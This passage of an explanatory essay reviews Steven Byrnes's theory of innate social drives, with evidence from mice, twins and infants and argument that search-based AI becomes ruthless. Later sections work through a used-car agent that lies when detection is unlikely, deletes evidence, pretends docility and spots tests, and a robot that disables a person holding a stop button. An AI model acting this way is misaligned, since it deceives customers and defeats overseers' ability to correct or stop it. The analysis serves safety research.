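But Sympathy Reward can also lead people away from kindness. Anna's reward for Ruth's broken wrist was 1 × 0.5 × (−8) = −4, and she would like to get rid of that penalty. She can help Ruth by taking her to hospital, which raises the last number. She can also reduce or remove the penalty without helping Ruth. If she stops thinking about Ruth, or thinks of her as a case and not as a person, the person signal never comes on. If she decides that Ruth is unimportant, the arousal drops. If she persuades herself that Ruth is exaggerating, the perceived feeling moves towards zero. And if she comes to see Ruth as an enemy, the penalty becomes a reward of +4.

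Byrnes lists all these escapes and thinks people use all of them. It doesn't surprise him that people look away from suffering, and he thinks they don't always do so because other forces hold their attention. People like to think of themselves as compassionate, anxiety makes some troubles hard to ignore, and other social drives, including love, also play a part. If he is right, Sympathy Reward accounts for only part of ordinary human kindness, and that part is rather unreliable.

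It also concerns how other people feel rather than what they want. On its own, it would favour slipping a harmless antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against her wishes. People can also misjudge others' feelings, because they tend to assume that others feel as they would themselves. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs him to watch the end of a video game, hears that he doesn't care about it, and thanks him joyfully anyway. Concern can also extend to things that have no feelings, as when a child worries about a teddy bear.

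Byrnes traces respect for other people's wishes mostly to Approval Reward. Anna wants Ruth to think well of her, and Ruth would be furious to learn about the antidepressant. Approval Reward also explains why people who have helped someone often feel better than they did before the trouble began. Sympathy Reward can explain only the relief, because the formula takes Anna from minus 4 back to zero when Ruth's pain goes away. Byrnes attributes the additional good feeling to the thought of being appreciated.

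### Pride, and honesty when nobody is watching

Approval Reward begins with real people being pleased or displeased with Anna. But since a thought can set off a reward, she can also get a weaker one by imagining how she would look to someone she admires. Byrnes thinks nearly everyone does this, perhaps 10,000 times a day, and mostly without noticing. For example, when someone important to him praises one of his essays, he gets an urge to reread it. He eventually concluded that he was picturing that person enjoying each paragraph.

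He believes this habit is the source of pride. Daniel Sznycer, an evolutionary psychologist who led a study of pride with Leda Cosmides and others, told Estrada, a writer for the University of California, Santa Barbara, that pride is an internal reward that draws people towards acts that others value. Cosmides added that people need to know what will bring approval before they act. Their account agrees with Byrnes's about what pride does, but it doesn't identify the circuit that produces it.

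Over time, the imagined audience shapes how Anna sees herself. Byrnes gives the example of someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers, she will think of the walks as what she really wants and of the reading as a weakness. If her friends are bookish, she will think the opposite. She will try to be what the people around her admire, and use her willpower for that.

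Honesty can develop in the same way. Suppose Anna could claim the cost of a train ticket she never bought, and nobody would check. Her friends admire honesty, and in the past she has enjoyed their respect and been ashamed when they caught her lying. Considering the false claim reminds her slightly of those occasions, and the thought becomes unpleasant. Being certain that nobody will find out doesn't remove the feeling. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which is uncomfortable even if you know the spider can't get out.

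A reader of *Social drives 1* objected that people feel guilty simply because they did wrong, even when confident no one will know. Byrnes answered that they might consciously believe no one will find out and still react a little as though someone could. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from 2026, he reports that when he is tempted to lie, an image of being caught and ashamed comes to mind. He also notes that people can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Since they can't hope to win a cartoon character's approval, at least some pride seems to work without any prospect of real approval. He was undecided for a long time about how much honesty depends on the chance of getting caught.

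Like the shop clerk who stays honest out of pride in the job, Anna isn't being kind in the strict sense. Her honesty also depends on the people around her. Byrnes says that Approval Reward can lead people to be honest or ruthless, clean or scruffy, according to what their friends and idols admire. The drive may be innate, but people learn most of its standards from others. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

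### What is anatomy and what is conjecture?

Byrnes is less confident about the later parts of his theory. He is sure about the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about the control of attention and the echo. He calls the social drives he builds from these parts "oversimplified at best". The latest version of the theory, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, is a preprint from May 2026.

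| Proposed part | Where Byrnes would look for it | How much is known |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors for faces and bodies | The superior colliculus in the brainstem, or an area next to it | Both areas are real, but he is unsure which one does the detecting |
| Learned predictors | Mostly the amygdala and nearby regions | The regions are real, but he hasn't pinned down the cells |
| Person signal | Perhaps the medial preoptic hypothalamus | His guess |
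| Predictor that carries the echo | Medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex | His guess |
| Friend-or-enemy signal | Probably two groups of cells in the medial hypothalamus that inhibit each other | To his knowledge, nobody has identified them |
| Arousal | The locus coeruleus, about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem | It controls alertness, but its role in sympathy is conjecture |

Anatomy generally supports the idea that such drives exist. In rodents, groups of neurons in the hypothalamus can control innate social behaviour, so it is reasonable to look there for human social drives too. But the human hypothalamus is small and deep, which makes it hard to see in a brain scanner, and it may differ from a rat's. The symbol grounding problem is also only as hard as Byrnes says if the cortex starts without any concept of a person, and anatomy alone can't show that it does.

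Some everyday feelings don't seem to fit the formula, under which people should enjoy their friends' successes and not pity wounded enemies. Byrnes used to regard envy of friends as a social instinct, but now thinks it is frustrated craving. A child who watches another child drink juice is reminded of the juice she can't have, and she might feel much the same in front of an empty shelf. Byrnes explains pity for enemies by suggesting that people can switch between seeing someone as a "friend" and as an "enemy" within a second or two, depending on what they pay attention to. For example, someone might condemn Genghis Khan's massacres and admire his leadership in a single sentence.

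These answers are plausible, but the second one makes the theory harder to test, because if the friend-or-enemy signal can flip that quickly, almost any mixture of feelings will fit the theory. The reader who raised these cases said Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to his model as he went along. Byrnes replied that much of his answer was early brainstorming and that he was "acutely aware of the risk of post-hoc storytelling".

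The same reader proposed several psychological experiments, but Byrnes doubted that they would settle anything. One was to see whether speakers get more stage fright when they look at more faces in the audience. Byrnes could explain more fright by saying that eye contact causes it, and less by saying that frightened speakers avoid people's eyes. He expects more from tracing the brain's wiring. Researchers could start with the cells that detect faces, find out where their signals go, and study each destination for the person signal.

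## What is the evidence that human kindness depends on innate drives?

Byrnes bases his belief in innate social drives largely on everyday life. His main example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* is the wish to be liked and admired. He argues that children want admiration from a very early age, even when it does nothing for them, and that adults are much the same. He says he would be far more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that some obscure bureaucrat did, even if the bureaucrat could do more for his goals. He thinks the wish exists in every culture, although some psychopaths seem to lack it almost completely. To him this variation suggests an innate drive, because people also differ in their sensitivity to pain and hunger, whereas nearly everyone picks up a learned behavior like scratching an itch with their fingernails.

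These observations are suggestive but have other explanations. A baby might learn to enjoy admiration because the people who admire her also feed her, and still enjoy it after she can feed herself. A person can also want to be admired without being compassionate. Byrnes's claim about people therefore needs support from scientists who were not trying to prove it.

### Switching care on and off in mice

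A male mouse that has never mated usually attacks newborn pups, while a virgin female usually looks after them. After mating, the male stops attacking at about the time his own pups are due, and soon starts carrying pups back to the nest and grooming them.

In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), working in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, looked for the cells behind parental care in mice. They concentrated on the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus. When mice cared for pups, 33 to 44 per cent of the cells that became active there made galanin, a signalling molecule.

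To find out whether mice need these galanin cells to care for pups, the team injected a virus that killed about 60 per cent of the cells on average. Three weeks after mating, only 2 of the 14 males that had lost more than half their galanin cells cared for pups, compared with 9 of 12 control males. Virgin females with similar losses did less nest-building and crouching over pups than controls, and many of them attacked the pups. General damage to the area was probably not the cause, because killing about 70 per cent of another type of cell there did not affect how males cared for pups.

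The team also tried the reverse. They made the galanin cells of six virgin males sensitive to light and shone blue light into the brain whenever a male touched a pup with his snout. The males attacked in 18 of 19 trials without the light, but held back in 16 of 18 trials with it and often groomed the pups at length instead.

Nobody had taught these males to groom pups, and they had no pups of their own, so their genes must have supplied much of the behaviour, along with cells that could turn it on. In a later study from the same laboratory, *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) found that the galanin cells receive signals from many brain areas and coordinate the motivation to parent as well as the movements. This matters for Byrnes because his theory is about what animals want as well as what they do.

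Byrnes compares social drives to hunger, and loneliness may be the closest match found so far. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) isolated adult female mice for up to five days, then returned them to the sisters they had lived with and measured how much time they spent together in ten minutes. Mice of all six strains sought extra contact after isolation, and the longer they had been alone, the more they sought. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. Some strains reacted much more strongly than others, so genes seem to affect how much a mouse minds being alone.

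Liu and colleagues found cells in the hypothalamus that were active while a mouse was alone and went quiet when it had company. Activating them made mice seek contact even when they already lived in a group. The mice also avoided the chamber where the cells were activated, which suggests that the activation felt unpleasant. Inhibiting the cells before a reunion made isolated mice less eager for contact. These cells seem to act roughly like a reward function's penalty for being alone. But a lonely mouse wants company to relieve its own discomfort and may not care how the other mouse feels.

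*Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes behaviour closer to sympathy. Mice that observed a cagemate in pain became stressed too, then groomed the cagemate and licked its injuries. The team traced this response to cells in the hypothalamus that release the hormone vasopressin into the amygdala. Cells in the amygdala then activate part of the midbrain that reinforces behaviour, so the observer is more likely to comfort its cagemate again.

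This looks much like Byrnes's proposed circuit, in which a brief echo of another's feeling leads to a reward or a penalty. It is harder to say whether the mouse is being kind. According to a commentary on the study, *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, levels of a stress hormone fell in both animals, so the observer may groom its cagemate partly to calm itself.

Comforting also depends on a mouse's upbringing. In *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior*, researchers stressed a mouse by restraining it for half an hour, then returned it to another mouse. Mice that had always lived together groomed a stressed partner more than an unstressed one, but mice isolated in adolescence showed a lasting impairment in this kind of helping. This fits Byrnes's view that social instincts need the right experience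 to work.

The mouse experiments are strong evidence that social behaviour is not entirely learned, at least in mice. The hypothalamus is an evolutionarily old part of the brain, and human compassion may have grown out of parental care. But people also send money to strangers they will never meet, and the experiments don't explain how a circuit for looking after pups could lead to that.

### What twins can reveal about callousness

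Researchers can't kill cells in people's brains, so much of the human evidence comes from people who already differ in their apparent concern for others. Psychopaths often understand other people well enough to manipulate them but seem not to care about them. In children, psychologists measure callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and little concern for others' feelings.

Twin studies estimate how much of the difference between children goes with differences in their genes. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home, so if identical twins are more alike, their genes are the likely reason. The simplest estimate is:

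heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

Suppose the correlation is 0.75 for identical twins and 0.40 for fraternal twins. Heritability is then twice the difference, or 70 per cent. The twins' shared home accounts for another 5 per cent (0.75 minus 0.70). The remaining 25 per cent covers everything that makes identical twins differ, including measurement error.

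Actual heritability estimates for callousness are often about this high. *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) analysed mothers' ratings of 8,958 pairs of twins at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16. The heritability of the children's starting level of callousness was 76.5 per cent. The heritability of the change in their callousness as they grew up was only 43.6 per cent, so experience could explain more of the differences in how it changed.

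Other studies have produced lower figures, and the results for young children are mixed. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* cites an earlier heritability estimate of 67 per cent for seven-year-olds. In nine- and ten-year-olds, the heritability of the emotional and interpersonal side of psychopathy was 64 per cent for boys and 49 per cent for girls. Most studies of teenagers and adults found that a shared home made little or no difference, but the study of five-year-olds found that it was important.

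These figures count against the idea that parents' teaching explains most of the differences in callousness within a society. But they don't show that kindness depends on an innate drive. Heritability measures how much of the difference between people is due to genes, so it can miss something that everybody inherits. Genes build human hands, but the heritability of the number of fingers is low because most people who have fewer than ten lost them in accidents. A learned trait can also be heritable. How many books a person reads probably depends partly on genes, although nobody is born with a drive to read novels.

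Genes can also affect kindness by changing how other people treat a child. Suppose a baby rarely smiles, and her parents, without meaning to, cuddle and talk to her less, so she gets fewer chances to learn that people are pleasant. Her identical twin would rarely smile either and would get the same treatment, so a twin study would count the result as genetic, even though it arose through learning. *Role of Callous and Unemotional (CU) Traits on the Development of Youth*, a review of research on callous children, points out that such interactions make purely innate causes hard to isolate. It also reports the view of psychologists Essi Viding and Eamon McCrory that nobody has identified genes linked to the development of psychopathy.

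Even if the cause were purely innate, the missing part might not be a social drive. A child might rarely look at people's eyes and so fail to notice that they are upset. Another might notice but be slow to learn from anything unpleasant, including other people's distress. Both could grow up callous with the usual reward for a friend's happiness intact. (Byrnes's own suggestion, that sociopaths have unusually low arousal, is partly about attention too, because arousal affects what a person notices.)

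Callousness may have several components. *Genetic and environmental aetiology of the dimensions of Callous-Unemotional traits* (Henry, Pingault and colleagues, 2015) analysed parents' reports on 5,092 pairs of 16-year-old twins. The model that best fitted the reports had a general factor and two specific factors, one for being callous and uncaring and the other for being unemotional. The two specific factors were unrelated to each other. A single weak drive might explain the general factor, but it could not easily explain all three.

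### Do babies prefer helpers?

In 2007 J. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported a result that seemed to show that very young babies care about kindness. If people learn to be kind, babies that young should show little sign of this. The babies watched a puppet try and fail to climb a steep hill. Sometimes a second puppet bumped the climber up, and sometimes a third bumped it down. When the researchers then offered the babies the helper and the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

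The babies may have liked the climber's bouncing at the top of the hill rather than the helping. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (Scarf and colleagues, 2012) found that changing which puppet went with the bouncing easily shifted babies' preferences. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) replied that the babies' choices depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. If the climber did not seem to be trying to get up the hill, babies had no reason to see the other puppet as a helper.

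The larger problem is that other researchers have often failed to find the preference at all. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, tested 32 babies with detailed advice from Hamlin, and exactly 16 reached for the helper. The ManyBabies project, in which laboratories around the world run the same experiment, reported results from 37 laboratories and 567 babies between 5.5 and 10.5 months old in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Of the babies who saw a climber, 49 per cent chose the helper, about what chance would produce. The project concluded that the preference is weaker than the early work suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

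This was a serious setback for the hill experiment, but other methods still give positive results. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) used a scene with a ball and measured where babies looked instead of what they reached for. Looking may be a more sensitive measure because each baby reaches only once.

Even newborns may tell friendly behavior from unfriendly behavior. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, showed pairs of videos to five-day-old babies. In one experiment, a figure approached another in one video and avoided it in the other. In two more experiments, a figure helped another in one video and hindered it in the other. The babies looked longer at the friendly videos in all three experiments, but only when the figures interacted socially. Five days leaves very little time to learn this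 preference, but the result needs a large replication like the one the hill experiment had.

Even if babies do prefer helpers, that would be weak evidence of kindness, since a selfish person also has good reasons to prefer helpful company. Babies may also be judging relationships rather than character. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) points out that a baby who sees one puppet help another might conclude that the two are close, without thinking that the helper is nice in general.

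Byrnes's theory doesn't require babies to judge puppets, because in it a drive can respond to a friend's happiness only after the child has learned to recognise it. The ManyBabies result therefore does little to weaken the theory. A solid finding that newborns understand helping could be harder to explain, because Byrnes thinks the cortex has to learn its concepts from scratch. He could reply that the newborns in the study by Geraci and colleagues had only a crude detector for friendly movement, much like the one he proposes for goslings.

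### Could kindness be mostly taught?

Many people think kindness is largely learned from society. The best argument for this is that people's moral circles, the sets of beings whose welfare they think matters, vary so much. For much of history, people who were loving parents and good neighbours also owned slaves and enjoyed public executions. Human genes have changed very little since then, so most of the change in what people will tolerate must have come from culture.

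One of Byrnes's readers argued to him that people learn much of their morality from their culture as they build up a picture of the world, and that innate social instincts supply only part of it. The reader added that an ancient Egyptian would probably disapprove of today's morality.

Twin studies can't refute this, because twins nearly always grow up in the same society at the same time. Height is highly heritable, yet in many countries average height rose a good deal over the last century as people ate better. Kindness could be just as heritable within one generation and still change greatly over several.

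Byrnes replies that people take in culture because innate drives make them want to. They copy the habits and preferences of people they look up to and ignore those of many others. People can also learn a culture's values without adopting them. An anthropologist may understand a village's rules about revenge killing better than most of the villagers do, without wanting to follow them.

On changing moral circles, Byrnes thinks people have many conflicting innate motives, including compassion, a sense of justice and spite. Charities appeal to some and xenophobic movements to others, and he agrees that it is hard to predict which will prevail. But he points out that no movement has ever campaigned for trees to have an even number of leaves. Compassion needs a special explanation because indifference is the normal attitude to most things.

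The point about leaves is good, but it doesn't rule out the rival view that people can learn to value almost anything. A society that taught its members to look after each other would probably do better than one that taught them to count leaves, so kind customs could have spread because they were useful.

Byrnes's point about copying is stronger, but it is evidence only for Approval Reward, a drive that can make people kind or cruel depending on whom they admire. Kindness might depend on that drive alone, and Sympathy Reward might not exist.

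People who are kind when everyone around them admires cruelty could help show whether kindness is innate or taught. Suppose a soldier can't bring himself to shoot a prisoner, although his officers have ordered it and his friends would admire him for doing it. An innate drive such as Sympathy Reward would easily explain his reluctance. If kindness is taught, he must have learned it from someone else, who might be his mother or his priest. Most people have learned from so many others that a single case would prove little.

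A better test would need people born without a working circuit for sympathy but otherwise normal, who grew up in ordinary families. If kindness is mostly taught, they should turn out about as kind as their siblings. If Byrnes is right, they should know the rules of kindness but not care much about other people's happiness. People who lost the circuit as adults would be less useful to study, because they might keep values they had already learned.

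Nobody can run this test until someone has found the circuit. Byrnes would also have to say in advance which drive he expects to matter, or he could explain any result by adding another drive.

### Does kindness depend on these drives, or do they only help?

Removing something can show whether a behaviour depends on it or is only helped by it. When Wu and colleagues removed galanin cells in mice, most of the males stopped caring for pups. The few that continued may have had enough of these cells left.

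There is no comparable experiment for human kindness. The closest substitute is studying psychopaths, but nobody knows exactly what they lack. There is good evidence that innate differences help make some people kinder than others, and the mouse circuits make it likely that innate social drives are part of the reason. But the claim that kindness depends on such drives is still an inference.

The inference is more reasonable for some drives than for others. Hardly anyone disputes that teaching needs some innate motive to work on, but that motive could be as general as a liking for warmth and food. The mouse experiments make it more likely than not that some of the necessary motives are specifically about other people, since social motives can clearly evolve and would have been advantageous. The evidence is weakest for the drive that would matter most for kindness, a reward for other people's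 happiness that doesn't depend on their approval. Geng and colleagues may have found something like it in mice, but nobody has yet found it in people.

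## Why expect an AI without these drives to be ruthless?

Evidence about mice and twins can't show what a machine would be like without social drives, and there is no brain-like AGI to examine. Byrnes therefore argues from how a highly capable AI would have to work. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he puts the argument to an imaginary optimist, who finds ruthlessness a strangely specific thing to expect. Byrnes agrees that it is. Almost nothing in the world is a ruthless sociopath, and a clod of earth certainly isn't. But a clod of earth can't found a company either, and his argument starts from there:

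1. An AI that runs a company for years or invents a new science can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work.
2. In practice there are only two explanations. Either the AI searches for actions that bring about what it wants, or it imitates people who already know what to do.
3. A search settles on whatever works, by any means available.
4. An AI that gets its abilities from search will therefore be ruthless, unless its designers prevent it.

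### How search leads to ruthlessness

Byrnes calls the kind of search in step 2 consequentialism. It includes learning from reward, as the child did with the stove, and planning, as she did to reach the biscuit tin. In both cases she ends up with an action because of its results.

Liron, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, described a simple example of step 3 when he interviewed Byrnes in 2026. It comes from a slide deck by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research. A robot in a grid world has to push boxes to a finishing point, and a person nearby holds a remote control with a stop button. The robot doesn't learn; it only searches through possible sequences of moves for the one that scores highest. The score takes no account of what happens to the person, but sequences in which the robot runs the person over score higher because then nobody can stop it.

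A programmer could add a large penalty for running people over, but the search might find a route that knocks the remote control out of the person's hand. Byrnes expects the same trouble with more sophisticated goals. If an AI's goal is to make a person happy and it searches widely enough for ways to guarantee that, one way is to drug him by force. Byrnes says that people who built reinforcement learning and planning systems in the 2010s, before language models became dominant, know from experience that such systems are ruthless when they work at all. He is glad to have ruthless AIs for some tasks, such as playing chess or designing chips.

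One of Byrnes's readers pointed out a counterexample: people plan and learn from reward, and most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes answers that evolution gave people social instincts, which step 4 allows for. His argument about machines therefore partly depends on his claim about people. If general rewards were enough to make children kind, he would have to point to something else that a brain-like AGI would lack, such as a long childhood.

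### Are there only two sources of competence?

Byrnes supports step 2 mainly by saying that he doesn't know of a third source. When a reader asked for the argument, he conceded that conventional programming can also produce impressive results, but he doubted that it could produce a superintelligence. He thought that if another approach looked likely to produce one, many people would be working on it and he would have heard about it. This is reasonable evidence about the methods of 2026, but weaker evidence about methods that nobody has invented yet.

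Byrnes's readers suggested several other possibilities. One was to let an AI that had learned by imitation think for a long time, and then train it on its own best conclusions. Byrnes replied that some of those conclusions would be wrong. The AI would become more confident in its mistakes and build on them in the next round, so it would eventually get worse. He thinks something has to sort the good ideas from the bad, and that the only sorting that works for long is to keep the ideas that lead to good results, which would be consequentialism again.

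Another suggestion was to connect many language models with ordinary software. Byrnes doubted that they could work with a whole new field of knowledge that existed only in their notes. He compared them to people who have never seen linear algebra and must invent it in one-hour shifts, leaving notes for whoever comes next. However good the notes were, nobody would have time to understand the new concepts well enough to add to them.

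A third reader observed that people also learn from things that surprise them, which is neither imitation nor a dangerous kind of search. This seems true of how people learn facts, but knowing facts isn't enough to decide what to do. A person who knows everything about a town's roads still needs a reason to drive somewhere and a way to choose the route.

The possibility of a mixture is harder to dismiss. An AI might get its character from imitating people and then use search to pursue the goals that character gives it, as a kind doctor searches for a cure. Byrnes thinks the search would gradually overwhelm the character if the AI kept learning for centuries with no new human examples. The reader who proposed the mixture thought developers could keep training the character as the AI learned. This dispute is mostly about language models.

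Byrnes's claim about brain-like AGI does not depend on step 2. By his definition, a brain-like AGI plans and learns from reward, so it gets its abilities from search whether or not there are other sources. He needs step 2 only for the broader conclusion that every kind of superintelligence would be ruthless by default. If someone discovered a third source of abilities, developers would have another kind of AI to choose from.

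### When does a lie pay?

The essay argues that an AI built on search would turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

Suppose an AI agent sells used cars, and its reward function gives it 2 points on average for an honest sale. If the agent lies about the rust and nobody notices, it gets a better price and 10 points. If somebody catches the lie, it loses 30 points. Let *p* be the probability of getting caught. The expected reward for lying is:

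10 × (1 − *p*) − 30 × *p* = 10 − 40*p*

Lying beats honesty when 10 − 40*p* is greater than 2, which means when *p* is below 0.2.

| Chance of getting caught | Expected reward for lying | Reward for honesty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −6 | 2 | Honesty |
| 20% | 2 | 2 | Equal |
| 10% | 6 | 2 | Lying |
| 0% | 10 | 2 | Lying |

In general, if an honest sale earns *H*, an unnoticed lie earns *G* and a detected lie costs *C*, lying wins when:

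*p* < (*G* − *H*) / (*G* + *C*)

A heavier penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. With a penalty of 150 points, lying still scores higher on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 5 per cent.

The developer meant to teach the agent that lying is bad, but the reward function can punish only the lies that somebody detects. What the agent learns depends on how well it can tell its customers apart. Suppose half of them inspect the car carefully and catch 80 per cent of lies, while the other half catch none. If an agent can't tell the two groups apart, its lies are caught 40 per cent of the time and earn it minus 6 points on average, so it learns to be honest with everyone. Under the same reward function, a more perceptive agent learns to be honest with the careful customers and lie to the others, which earns it an average of 6 points a sale, compared with 2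 for the honest agent.

The agent can also gain by making itself harder to catch. If the chance of being caught is 40 per cent and the agent can reduce it to 10 per cent by deleting the photographs of the rust, the expected reward for lying rises from minus 6 to 6. That is 4 points better than honesty, so deleting the photographs is worthwhile as long as doing so reduces the agent's reward by less than 4 points.

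Byrnes develops this worry in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*. A behaviorist reward function scores an agent's visible actions and their results, and ignores what the agent is thinking. He believes that nearly all the reward functions in the research literature are of this kind. He argues that they would eventually lead to an AI that pretends to be docile while it looks for chances to do something terrible.

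One of Byrnes's readers objected that looking for chances to cheat may not be worthwhile if they are rare and the penalties are severe. The reader expected to do badly by pretending to care about friends and exploiting them when possible, because people are good at reading each other and keeping up two stories takes effort. Under the formula, honesty is the better choice if *p* is high enough. But Byrnes thinks keeping up two stories is easy, since people do it whenever they discuss what happens in a television drama and then what the actors are like. He thinks most people find lying tiring because it upsets them, and that a sociopath doesn't have this problem.

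The reader also expected developers to be much better at checking an AI than people are at checking each other, since they can look inside it and test it in invented situations. Byrnes replied that a clever AI would recognise the tests, and that training away any visible sign of scheming might only teach it to hide its thoughts. A ruthless agent can also do whatever an honest one does to earn rewards when that is useful, so he thinks training would at best fail to favour honesty over careful dishonesty. Even perfect checking would only produce an agent like the first shop clerk, who gives the right change because of the camera.

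Human honesty seems to include a discomfort with lying that the formula leaves out. Anna finds even the thought of claiming for a train ticket she never bought unpleasant, though nobody would check. If the car seller also lost 8 points whenever it told a lie, noticed or not, its expected reward for lying would be 2 − 40*p*, which is never more than the 2 points for honesty. This fixed penalty would remove the incentive to lie even when there was no chance of being caught, which no penalty for detected lies can do. However, some part of the system would have to recognise every lie to penalise it. If it missed some, the agent could learn which ones.

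All of this assumes that the agent comes to want roughly what its reward function scores, which shard theorists dispute.

### Experiments with social rewards

Researchers have trained simple agents with and without a reward for how others are doing, and compared the results. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), from DeepMind, is a well-known early example. Five agents learned to collect apples in two video games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some of the agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Agents rewarded only for their own apples did badly as a group in both games.

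The team then gave some agents a penalty for doing better than the others, which they compared to guilt, or for doing worse, which they compared to envy. The guilt penalty worked well in Cleanup but helped only a little in Harvest. In Cleanup groups where all five agents had it, two regularly cleared the waste and the whole group had more to eat. The envy penalty did not improve cooperation in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single agent with it could protect the orchard by fining the greedy agents. Each fine took 1 point from the agent that imposed it and 50 from its target, so the group lost much of what it had saved.

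Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that the guilty agents were fairly easy to exploit, and guilt worked only when most of the group had it. This kind of guilt also differs from kindness, because an agent that dislikes being ahead could fix that by throwing away its own apples. In a separate test, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer neighbour's apples, without gaining any themselves. A reward that refers to other agents can make an agent generous or spiteful, depending on its form.

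More recent experiments are closer to Byrnes's Sympathy Reward. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) based their simplest experiment on monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food at every step and can eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can't act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The round ends if either agent goes ten steps with low energy.

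The Possessor gets rewards for reducing its "drive", a measure of how far it is from the state it needs to be in. Yoshida and Man tried four versions. In the first, the Possessor knew and cared only about its own energy. In the second, it could also see the Partner's energy. In the third, it couldn't see the Partner's energy, but half of the Partner's drive counted towards its own:

drive = Possessor's drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

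The fourth version combined this coupling with the ability to see the Partner's energy. Yoshida and Man trained each version 20 times. Without the coupling, the Possessor hardly ever passed food, even when it could see that the Partner was hungry. With the coupling, it learned to keep both of them fed. A coupled Possessor that couldn't see the Partner's energy gave it food all the time to be safe, while one that could see it passed food more often when the Partner needed it.

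In a 2025 version of the experiment, the drive is about 3.00 at low energy and 0.05 at high energy, so eating reduces a hungry agent's drive by 2.95. If the Possessor has high energy and the Partner is hungry, passing the food reduces the coupled drive by half of that, or about 1.5. By not eating, the Possessor takes a 10 per cent risk of becoming hungry itself, but this raises its expected drive by only about 0.3, so passing is clearly better. Without the coupling, passing carries the same risk and has no benefit, so what the Possessor knows about its Partner makes no difference. If both are hungry, eating reduces the drive by 2.95 and passing by only 1.5, so even the coupled agent has reason to feed itself first.

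A selfish agent will unsurprisingly keep its food when the other agent is useless to it. Yoshida and Man ran a fairer test in another world, where both agents could move about and either might have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought it food. Each therefore had a selfish reason to keep the other alive. Agents without the coupling still didn't learn to help, but this may only mean that they were too simple to discover the benefits of mutual aid. A cleverer selfish agent might well rescue its partner in case it later needed rescuing itself, and leave the partner to starve once it no longer needed the partner's help.

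Real animals can't read each other's energy levels directly. In the follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), the agents had to judge them from outward expressions. Both agents expressed their energy levels in the same way, so the Possessor could learn what its own expressions meant and use this to interpret the Partner's. This is much like the echo in Byrnes's theory, in which Anna's predictors learn from her own misery and later respond to Ruth's. In a world where the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor, the pair survived for 356 steps on average when the Possessor could see the Partner's expressions but had no coupling. Adding coupling raised the average to 2,625.

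When Yoshida and Man didn't train the part that interpreted expressions, so that its readings were arbitrary, coupled pairs still survived for about 1,100 to 1,600 steps. They couldn't fully explain this, but it suggests that some of the helping didn't depend on the Possessor understanding how its Partner felt. The method relies on the two agents having the same expressions, so it wouldn't transfer easily to an AI whose body was nothing like a person's.

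Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the food-sharing task with an agent that plans but doesn't learn, so that every step of its reasoning was open to inspection. The agent switched from eating to passing once the coupling reached about 0.91. After passing, its energy was 0.54 and its partner's was 0.44, compared with 0.79 and 0.19 when it ate. It stopped helping when Sanyal removed the coupling or fed the coupling false information about the partner. In a corridor world, a coupling of 0.25 was enough to produce a rescue when the agents used little energy, but when they used more, no strength Sanyal tried was enough, so an agent may need spare resources as well as concern. Sanyal points out that without the coupling, nothing in this agent connects the partner's state to its choices, so the experiment can't show that observation never leads to helping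 in richer systems.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) cites a finding of this kind as evidence that care can emerge when an agent's needs extend to include another's. "Emerge" overstates the result, because the researchers added the other agent's needs by hand. The experiments show that knowing about a need is different from caring about it, and that adding one term to a reward function can be enough to produce help. They provide much less evidence about whether the term is necessary. None of these agents grew up among kind companions, as Alice's AGI does in the recipe that Byrnes rejects, so the experiments don't test that recipe. The agents also couldn't ignore an unhappy partner, whereas people can and, according to Byrnes's own theory, often will.

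### Is indifference so dangerous?

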